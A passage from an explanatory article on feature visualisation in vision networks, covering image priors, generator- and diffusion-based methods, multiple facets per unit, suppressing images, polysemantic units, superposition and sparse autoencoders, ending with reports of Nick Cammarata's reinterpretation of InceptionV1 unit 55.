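MACO fixes the magnitude of every frequency at its average, so the search can't put a small object on a blank background, even if the unit responds only to that object. The leftover waves have to appear elsewhere in the image. Fel and colleagues deal with this by averaging the size of the pixel gradients over the whole search and making the regions with small gradients transparent in the final picture.

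To compare the methods, the researchers made images for 500 classes in each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers assigned the intended class to 48–97% of the MACO images and 20–64% of the images from the Fourier method. The MACO images were also statistically closer to photographs. But there was a trade-off between realism and activation. Removing the crops and the noise for one transformer more than doubled the average logit, from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs.

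A natural spectrum doesn't guarantee a useful picture of every unit. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found the six neurons that contributed most to a classification and used MACO to synthesise an image that activated them together. They then tested whether the image preserved the original prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 92% for ResNet50 but only 11% for a standard vision transformer. Using six features of a sparse autoencoder instead of six neurons raised the transformer's accuracy to 99% and lowered ResNet50's to 83%. MACO's prior was the same in both conditions, so the main obstacle for the transformer was the choice of unit.

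### Learned generators and reference photographs

Hand-written rules capture only a small part of what makes a photograph look real. A generator is a network that learns the rest from examples and turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they caused in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. During training, each reconstruction had to match its photograph in both its pixels and the activations it produced. It also had to pass as a real photograph to a second network trained to tell the two apart.

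The researchers froze the generator G and the network under study and searched for the best code y:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient runs backwards from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. The code has 4,096 numbers, one for each neuron in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. A small penalty (λ = 0.005) and a limit on each number keep the code within the range that real photographs produce.

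Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search can adjust a whole object. The pictures were far more lifelike than earlier ones and showed single, centred objects such as a table lamp. When the researchers used codes from convolutional layers instead, they got repeated fragments. Each number in such a code describes a small region, which they suspect makes it hard for the search to coordinate distant parts of the image. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was.

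Photographs can guide the search without a generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations in several layers to the distribution that real reference images produce, instead of maximising the activation. Suppose one channel has the activations 0, 0, 1 and 6 at four positions in a reference photograph, and 4, 5, 3 and 6 in the synthesised image. The method pairs them in order of size, so the 3 and the 4 should fall to 0, the 5 should fall to 1 and the 6 should stay. The synthesised image then has one strong response, as in the photograph, and loses the repeated copies of the feature.

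VITAL's references for a class are random photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network they are image patches that activate it strongly. Those patches may share a background, so VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Grass behind a bird's beak should then get little weight when visualising a beak detector.

Görgün and colleagues tested the images with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. For ResNet50, CLIP identified the intended class in 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's high score is hard to interpret because its search copies statistics from photographs of the class, so the images may look like the class even in ways that matter little to ResNet50's decision.

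MACO performed worse in the same experiments than in those of Fel and colleagues. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the MACO images optimised for that network. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, which may explain some of the gap.

### Many likely images instead of one extreme

A search for a maximum returns an extreme image, which can be unrepresentative even under a good prior. For example, if every pixel value in random noise follows a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image is uniform grey, but a random sample of 150,528 such values will almost never look uniform. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of feature visualisation in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* and propose to explain a unit with a distribution of images.

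They start from the distribution p of natural images and look for a new distribution q with an average activation of at least m. Many distributions qualify, so they choose the one closest to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

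Here s(x) is the activation, β is a strength that depends on m, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 900 have an activation of 0, 90 have an activation of 1 and 10 have an activation of 2. With β = 2.3, the exponential gives each photograph in these groups a weight of about 1, 10 and 100 respectively, so the groups' total weights are about 900, 900 and 1,000. A sample from q then takes about a third of its images from each group. With β = 0, every photograph is equally likely to be sampled, and as β grows, the sample concentrates on the ten with the highest activation.

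The usual alternative is a cutoff. Keeping every photograph with an activation of at least 1 leaves 100, of which 90 barely qualify. Zhou and colleagues show that cutoffs tend to produce such borderline examples, and that changing the threshold slightly can replace many of them. The exponential version also stays closer to natural images than a cutoff with the same average activation.

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images, so a new method approximates it with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate and nudges the image towards a higher activation. Researchers tested it on features that a close relative of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model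 trained without labels. For 100 random features, with the activations tuned to similar levels, four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

The method needs more time and memory than MACO, and the diffusion model limits how varied its images can be. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. But they criticise methods that steer a diffusion model with a text prompt, since a prompt can't easily express a feature that has no name.

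Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid a separate search for each image. They train a model to arrange CLIP's numerical descriptions of images around two centres, one for high activation and one for low. To make a new image, they move an existing photograph's description towards a centre and pass the result to a diffusion model. The method relies on two large pretrained models. They compared their images with those of an earlier method by predicted activity in seven brain regions. Their images raised activity more in three regions, less in three and equally in one, and were better at lowering it in all seven.

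### Looking inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualised features of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A separate decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. The researchers ran gradient ascent on the latent because working through the decoder was about ten times slower and added checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

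The same feature may be active at different stages of noise removal for different reasons, so they made a separate image for each of up to three stages at which it was most often active. The network also expects an amount of noise that depends on the stage. To supply it, they replaced the latent z before each forward pass with

√ᾱ·z + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. When ᾱ is 0.25, for example, the network receives half of z plus 0.87 of the noise. In tests, this correction improved some pictures and spoiled others.

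Latents need their own regularisers. Most values in a normal latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder turns values outside that range into oversaturated colours. One penalty squares the excess, so a value of 5 gets a penalty of (5 − 3)² = 4. Another keeps the latent's average near 0 and its spread near 1. The researchers also used slight shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and filtered high frequencies out of the gradient.

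The starting image mattered more than any of these. Searches from random noise collapsed into high-frequency patterns on every channel and feature the researchers compared. They therefore started the search from an image that the diffusion model generated while they artificially amplified the feature. For one sparse-autoencoder feature, the final pictures consistently showed diagonal strokes, although the amplified images had no consistent diagonal structure. This is evidence that the search does not simply reproduce its starting image. The photographs and artworks that activated the feature had no object in common, but they shared a diagonal composition.

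For raw channels, the method raised activations well above their normal range but mostly failed to produce recognisable objects. The comparison covers one layer and the first 30 channels and features, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

### Rebuilding an image from its embedding

Feature inversion uses the same method to find an image that reproduces a whole set of activations, rather than one that maximises a single activation. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, does this for a small version of DINOv3 that summarises any image in 384 numbers, called its embedding. He takes the embedding of a photograph and searches for an image whose embedding points in the same direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two.

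DINOv3 learned to give similar embeddings to different crops and alterations of the same photograph. Jensen applies the same kinds of crops and alterations during the search, so the search gains little from high-frequency noise that works only in one exact position. He also adds a total variation penalty and generates the pixels with an untrained transformer, whose structure makes some images easier to reach than others.

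Given a photograph of an alpine landscape, the method produces new scenes with mountains, snow and a lake. The scenes differ between runs, as expected when many images share nearly the same 384 numbers. They are also more saturated than the original, have higher contrast, and contain misplaced or duplicated objects. Jensen attributes much of this to his own pipeline and advises readers to discount it in the images he produces the same way for about 12,000 directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

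With inversion, researchers can compare the recovered image with the original photograph. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and inverts five modern networks. It measures how closely each recovered image resembles the original, and runs the recovered image back through the network to see whether the features match. These checks can distinguish an accurate image from one that is only plausible. A picture of a single unit has no original, so researchers need other ways to find out what the prior has added.

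### Which parts come from the prior?

A synthesised picture for the class "lawn mower" may include grass. In the 2016 generator experiments, this was taken as a sign that the unit had learned to respond to grass as well as to the machine. Photographs of mowers on lawns can't establish that. But the generator was trained on ImageNet too, so it may have added the grass itself.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much their generator itself shaped the images it produced. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled at random for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. Although the generator was trained only on normal photographs, its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours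 and washed-out detail. Its pictures for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

They also investigated why some synthesised images didn't show a whole object. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed the bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved these photographs into their own class and retrained the network, the synthesised image for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. The earlier fragments therefore reflected what the unit had learned from its training images.

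These experiments show that a strong prior doesn't erase what a unit has learned, but the prior could still add something of its own to the pictures. The retrained networks also had the same design as the one used to train the generator. The pictures were worse for InceptionV1 and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, so anyone comparing the three networks could mistake the drop in picture quality for a difference in what the networks had learned.

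A simpler check is to keep the prior and change the unit. While tuning their method, Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape in an image for one channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same random seed, so it couldn't be evidence about that channel. Researchers can also keep the unit and change the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) does this by inverting the same features with plain pixels, an untrained generator and a diffusion model. Details that appear with all three are less likely to come from any one prior.

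The advantage of a weak prior is that recognisable structure in the image has few possible sources other than the network. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators for this reason, and they note that an image may need to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on. But with a weak prior, the search may find patterns that would never occur in a photograph, or people may be unable to interpret the image and conclude that the unit detects nothing in particular. Even weak priors affect how the image looks. A total variation penalty, for example, can make shapes soft and smooth, and a viewer may wrongly think that the unit prefers such shapes.

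Strong priors make synthesised images more realistic, which is useful because a vision network normally receives photographs, and how a unit responds to realistic images is often the practical question. People can also describe realistic images more easily. However, researchers may mistake details supplied by the generator for features the unit responds to. The more complete and convincing the scene, the harder it is to tell which details raised the activation.

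Researchers can test whether a network relies on a detail by removing it from a photograph. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes how they used a generator to synthesise images that should make a captioning network produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. The generator could have failed to draw the birds, so they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

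## Several different images for one unit

Even a realistic image can show only part of what a unit responds to, because the search returns one image and the unit may respond strongly to several kinds. Researchers call each kind a facet. For example, an output unit for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park.

### Why a search finds only one facet

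Suppose a unit's output is the activation of the 3×3 edge filter from the first section plus 0.9 times the activation of that filter's negative. An edge that is dark on the left scores 3, and the reversed edge scores 2.7. Gradient ascent can end at either edge, depending on the random starting image. But a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring result will see one edge and may conclude that the unit ignores the other.

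Running more searches doesn't help if a continuous series of images connects the facets, because every search can move along the series to the same image, the one with the strongest response. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with complex cells, neurons in the brain's visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain angle and width, whatever their exact position. In one standard model of such a cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes, but it is slightly stronger at one position than at the rest. Four out of six searches from random noise ended at that position. The resulting image looks just like the one for a simple cell, which responds only when the stripes are in the right place.

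A search can also mix facets in one image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out that the usual objective doesn't specify which kind of bell pepper to draw, so one part of the image may become a red pepper and another a green one. This could explain why many earlier class pictures contained fragments that didn't fit together.

### Using groups of photographs

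One way to separate the facets is to sort real photographs into groups and run a search for each group. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) grouped the photographs of a class by their activations in the layer just before the logits. During each group's search, they let the gradient flow back only through the neurons in that layer that were active for the group. Suppose the "orange" logit adds up one neuron for whole fruit and another for slices. If the gradient is blocked at the slice neuron, the search can raise the logit only by producing an image of whole fruit.

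Wei and colleagues also switched off a random half of the neurons in the last two layers before the logits. Different random halves produced images with different poses, species and scales. Changing the starting noise had less effect.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune left the network unchanged and chose the starting image instead. Their procedure for a class is:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
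2. Record each photograph's 4,096 activations in the layer before the logits.
3. Compress the 4,096 numbers to 50, and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest its centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average image.

For a unit inside the network, they replaced the class photographs with the 1,000 images that activated the unit most, out of 50,000.

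The "bell pepper" unit produced separate pictures of a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "movie theater" unit produced pictures of rows of seats and of the outside of the building. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, a unit's pictures differed, at first in details such as rotation and colour, and in later layers in the number and kind of objects.

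A different starting image doesn't always lead to a different facet. A search that started from stuffed peppers produced whole ones. The network may give little weight to the stuffing, or whole peppers may be easier to reach from there. For some units in the later layers, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures don't mean that a unit has ten facets. One unit's picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top photographs also included whales and sharks. The researchers couldn't tell from the experiments whether the unit detected "something underwater" or the clusters were too coarse to separate the animals from the divers.

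### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler method that needs no photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The measure used to compare the images comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture.

For each image, the program computes a table called a Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of channels c and d in a layer:

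G(c, d) = Σ a(i, j, c)·a(i, j, d)

The sum runs over all positions (i, j). An entry is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places. The program then treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and computes the diversity term

C = −Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} (G_p·G_q) / (‖G_p‖ ‖G_q‖)

where p and q run over the images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions, and the minus sign turns similarity into a penalty. The search maximises the images' activations and C together.

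Suppose a layer has two channels, one for stripes and one for green, and an image has two positions. In image P, both channels have an activation of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of the Gram matrix are 4. In image Q, the stripes channel has its activation of 2 at the first position and the green channel has its 2 at the second, so the matrix has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The cosine between the two matrices is 32/(8 × 5.66), or about 0.71. If we move everything in P to the second position, its matrix stays the same and the cosine with the original is 1. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not moving the same pattern elsewhere.

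Unit 143 in the module mixed4a shows how the diversity term can correct a mistaken reading of a unit. The ordinary picture had two eyes and only downward-curving edges, so it looked like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, and what they mainly shared was fur texture. The real images that activated the unit broadly confirmed this reading. One showed a spoon, which a dog-head detector would have no reason to respond to, but its colour and texture were similar to those of dog fur.

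For unit 9 in mixed5a, adding the term produced images of several kinds of ball, where the ordinary search had produced a single image. Real photographs also showed that the unit responds to balls of varied appearance. However, the synthesised images didn't cleanly separate the kinds into, say, footballs in one picture and golf or tennis balls in another. They support the interpretation that the unit responds to balls, but they are a poor guide to which kinds it distinguishes.

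Optimising the images to differ from one another can also create details that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. The images may differ in ways that real objects don't. A difference between two synthesised images therefore gives researchers only a hypothesis about the unit, which they can test on photographs with and without the detail.

### How different should the images be?

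If the diversity term has too much weight, the search will produce images that barely activate the unit. Cadena and colleagues therefore use the largest weight that keeps the average activation above 90% of what the search reaches without the term.

They also reward a larger minimum distance between any two images, because a high average distance doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose we describe each of four striped images by the position of its crests, given as an angle around a circle. The average distance between pairs is 120° whether two images are at 0° and two at 180°, or the four are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. But the minimum distance is 0° in the first set, which contains duplicates, and 90° in the second.

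Cadena and colleagues applied the method to all 256 units in a fairly early layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier. Within the 90% limit, the smallest distance grew at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold for some. A copy of the network with random weights showed much less of this flexibility, so the flexibility came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the background's colour or the position of the lines. Another responded only when there was a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape could be any of several sizes and colours.

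The researchers measured the distance between images by their activations in the preceding layer, and these results depend on that choice. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists both the choice of measure and how far apart the images should be as open questions.

Some units have facets that share no visual pattern. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". For neurons like this, the paper presents separate synthesised images for facets such as text, faces, logos and architecture.

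### Images that suppress a unit

A program finds the image x that suppresses a unit most by following the gradient downhill, replacing x with x − η∇a(x). For a unit with a ReLU, the program must minimise the sum that enters the ReLU. For the edge filter, this search ends at the reversed edge.

Minimising shows which patterns lower the unit's sum, as opposed to patterns that don't affect it. A flat patch and a reversed edge both give the edge filter an activation of 0, but their effects differ when they appear alongside the preferred edge. If the top two rows of the patch contain the preferred edge, a blank bottom row leaves the sum at 2, while a reversed edge there lowers it to 1.

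Goh and colleagues found that negative sums in CLIP are often interpretable, and that the images that inhibit a neuron most can often be seen as a very abstract opposite of what it responds to. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, had strongly negative values for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) synthesised the most and least exciting images for network models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the monkey looks at a grey screen, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. The least exciting images for these neurons had a clear structure, such as stripes at another angle or a different combination of contours and colours. When the researchers checked the models against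 recordings from the monkeys, the photograph that the model ranked lowest for a steadily firing neuron tended to push that neuron's activity below its resting level.

The method was uninformative for neurons that barely respond to most images. These neurons had hardly any activity to suppress, so the photograph that the model ranked lowest could fall almost anywhere in the ranking of recorded responses. A simulated complex cell likewise had no coherent set of least exciting photographs, because many unrelated images left it equally inactive.

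### Combining units into directions

For unit 55 in mixed4e, the diversity term produces images of cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units may not always be the best things to visualise. Researchers can also generate an image for a weighted mix of units.

If a layer has 256 channels, its activations at one position are 256 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The space of all such points is called activation space, and each unit is one of its axes. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each unit, and the search maximises

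v·a(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + …

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

*Feature Visualization* adds the activations of two units, one that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, and the resulting picture is a black-and-white mosaic. Gradually shifting the weighting in the sum from one unit to another produces a series of intermediate pictures. However, activations of 10 and 0 give the same sum as 5 and 5, so a picture made this way may show only one of the patterns.

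Directions may also represent things that no single unit does. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't find a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspect the information lies in a direction or some more complicated structure.

### Are single units easier to interpret than random directions?

If any direction can be visualised, single units may be no more meaningful than other directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using a network for handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They chose directions at random and found the real images that scored highest along each one. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. For one random direction, they were digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded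 that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and randomly rotated the axes of the layer's activation space, which replaced each unit with a random direction. They counted how many different concepts, such as objects, parts and textures, the layer detected before and after the rotation. A unit or direction counted as a detector if it was most active in roughly the regions that people had labelled with the concept. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

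The rotation destroyed no information, because a later layer can reverse it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers of a similar network and got an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The network can use the rotated layer almost as well as the original, although its individual units are much harder for people to interpret.

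Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups judged a direction. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images, while Bau and colleagues scored each direction over a whole dataset. The longer 2017 paper includes a random direction whose top patches consistently show heads, but which matches the labelled heads across the dataset less well than a single unit does. So top images can make a direction look more selective than it is. The concept count also has a weakness, because it leaves out patterns that aren't on the list of labels. But this would explain Bau and colleagues' result only if random directions detected unlisted patterns far more often than single units do. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units, which fits both findings.

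One likely reason the units' axes are special is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this kind of explanation by changing the activation function so that it favours other axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes. Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares copies of a small image classifier that started from different random weights, and finds that they match better along their original axes than after a random rotation.

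However, a single unit can be easier to interpret than most random directions and still be harder to interpret than a carefully chosen one. Researchers now often use directions found by sparse autoencoders, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes as the dominant remedy for units that mix several concepts.

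## Units that respond to seemingly unrelated things

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is unit 55 in InceptionV1's module mixed4e, the cat, fox and car unit from *Feature Visualization*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it as the main illustration of polysemanticity. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, the paper's second author, withdrew that interpretation. He now thinks the unit detects a single shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

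### Polysemantic units and facets

A "multifaceted" unit also responds to images that look very different, but people can name what the images have in common. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face, while earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately. Olah and colleagues treat polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted units, in which the facets are unrelated.

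It can be hard to judge whether the things a unit responds to are related. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes a texture detector that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. Turtles and guitars have little in common as objects, but shells and fretboards both have regular lines across them, so it makes sense that a texture detector responds to both.

Olah and colleagues considered whether cat faces and car fronts might also share a feature. They rejected the idea because the synthesised images for unit 55 showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

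Polysemantic units make it much harder to use a network's weights to work out what it computes. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition is one explanation of why polysemantic units exist. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the image that the network represents, such as "car front". The argument has four steps:

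1. A network can make use of more features than it has units.
2. Most features are absent from most images, so any two of them rarely appear together.
3. If two directions overlap slightly, one feature on its own produces a small false signal for the other, which a ReLU can remove. Larger errors occur only when both features are present.
4. Training therefore favours packing in extra features, because they help often and the errors are rare.

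A large layer has room for many directions that overlap only slightly. The module mixed4e has 832 channels, so at most 832 directions in its activation space can all be at right angles to one another. But two random directions in that space are typically close to perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.03 (a right angle has a cosine of 0). Olah and colleagues note that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

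A small example shows how this produces polysemantic units. Suppose a layer has four units and stores six features, each by giving two of the units an activation of 1:

| Feature | Active units |
|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 and 2 |
| Car front | 1 and 3 |
| Guitar | 1 and 4 |
| Ball | 2 and 3 |
| Bread | 2 and 4 |
| Keyboard | 3 and 4 |

In a simple example with four units, a cat face activates units 1 and 2, a car front units 1 and 3, a guitar units 1 and 4, and a ball units 2 and 3, each with a value of 1. Unit 1 therefore responds to cat faces, car fronts and guitars. A unit in the next layer can still detect cat faces by adding the activations of units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. A cat face gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and a car front gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This fails when a photograph contains both a cat face and a car front. The four activations are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the corresponding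 detectors for guitars (2 + 0 − 1) and balls (1 + 1 − 1) each give 1, although the photograph shows neither.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see when this trade-off pays, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each network received a list x of artificial features, compressed it to a shorter list Wx, and tried to rebuild the original as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Some features counted more than others towards the error. The network had five features to represent with two hidden numbers. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important features as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

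The toy models prove that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare enough, but they don't show how common superposition is in a vision network. Elhage and colleagues chose the features for the toy models and set how often each one appeared, whereas nobody has a list of the features that InceptionV1 uses.

*Zoom In* offers one circuit in InceptionV1 as evidence. A unit in module mixed4c detects cars from their wheels and windows. The next layer has no comparable car unit. Instead, the car detector feeds into several units that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Because the network had a pure car unit, Olah and colleagues inferred that it can tell cars from dogs and mixes the two to save units. A later layer can separate them again as long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same picture.

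*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. This can happen when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the units' axes. Suppose "cat face" adds 1 to both of two units, while "car front" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first unit responds to both features, even though there are only as many features as units. The random rotation in *Network Dissection* made units harder to interpret in this way without adding any features.

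### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features in overlapping directions, researchers can look for those directions with a sparse autoencoder, which they train while the original network stays fixed. It takes the activations x at one position and computes a list of feature activations

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and then uses them to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ:

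x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

There are usually several times as many directions as units. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises each active feature in proportion to how much it contributes, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each x from only a few features.

In the four-unit example, a cat face gives the activations 1, 1, 0, 0. An autoencoder with one direction per unit would need two active features, giving a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 before multiplying by λ. A single direction along (1, 1, 0, 0) reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41, which is the length of that vector. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards a "cat face" direction, even though it is given no labels for cats.

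By the same arithmetic, a sparse autoencoder can join things that ought to be separate. If keyboards almost always appeared alongside cat faces, the penalty would be 2 with one direction for the pair, (1, 1, 1, 1), and about 2.83 with separate directions. The directions it finds therefore reflect the penalty and the image statistics as well as the network under study.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1. Gorton trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as input units.

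Gorton looked first at curve detectors, which are among the best-understood units in the network. In mixed3b, each unit of this kind responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations, with some gaps. When Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, some matched the known units and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network therefore carries information about those orientations that a researcher would miss by looking at units one at a time.

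The missing curve detectors can be explained without superposition, however. A curve halfway between two units' preferred orientations may excite both weakly, and an autoencoder with spare features can give that combination its own feature. This could happen even in a layer with plenty of units, just as a screen with no yellow lights can show yellow by combining red and green.

The autoencoders also split some units that looked polysemantic. Researchers had been unable to classify unit 44 in one early layer, but its responses separated into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained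 two more autoencoders with a stronger L1 penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew.

This supports the idea that unit 359 combines two features, but the autoencoder might equally split a unit with two related facets, such as left-facing and right-facing heads. Gorton presents the results as examples rather than a systematic survey. The results come from the early layers, so they don't settle what unit 55 in mixed4e detects.

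### Cammarata's reversal

In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the units in InceptionV1 that respond to seemingly unrelated things. He blames the network's architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and interpretability tools too weak to make sense of the result. He presents this as a "working hypothesis".

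In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, written for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) reports how Nick Cammarata reinterpreted unit 55. His team tuned the regularisers to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at which images suppress the unit. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. Cammarata concluded that the unit detects V shapes. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he also checked the unit's connections to earlier and later units.

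On this account, the earlier pictures were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. A network trained on it has many units for fur, eyes and whiskers. A search for an image that maximises a V detector's activation can drift towards animal faces, which have a V-shaped outline and also activate many of those units. A person looking at the resulting picture will notice the whiskers rather than the V shape.

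Even if the image drifted, the whiskers still matter, because gradient ascent adds details that raise the activation, at least in that picture. *Zoom In* used this to argue that synthesised images reveal causes rather than coincidences. Cammarata's reading could still be right if whiskers contribute little compared with the V in ordinary photographs. It also has to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed, since a pair of legs can form a V but so can many other things.

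The essay also argues that if the network stored its car feature among dog units, some later unit would have to combine their activations to recover the car. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that he has seen no other circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

According to 高, his team traced gradients through the circuit, switched off parts of the circuit, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. These include a car seen from the front and a dog looking at the photographer. The units' activation then feeds into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. The synthesised images had shown dogs because the search kept ending at dogs, just as it had drifted towards animals for unit 55.

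### Growth instead of packing

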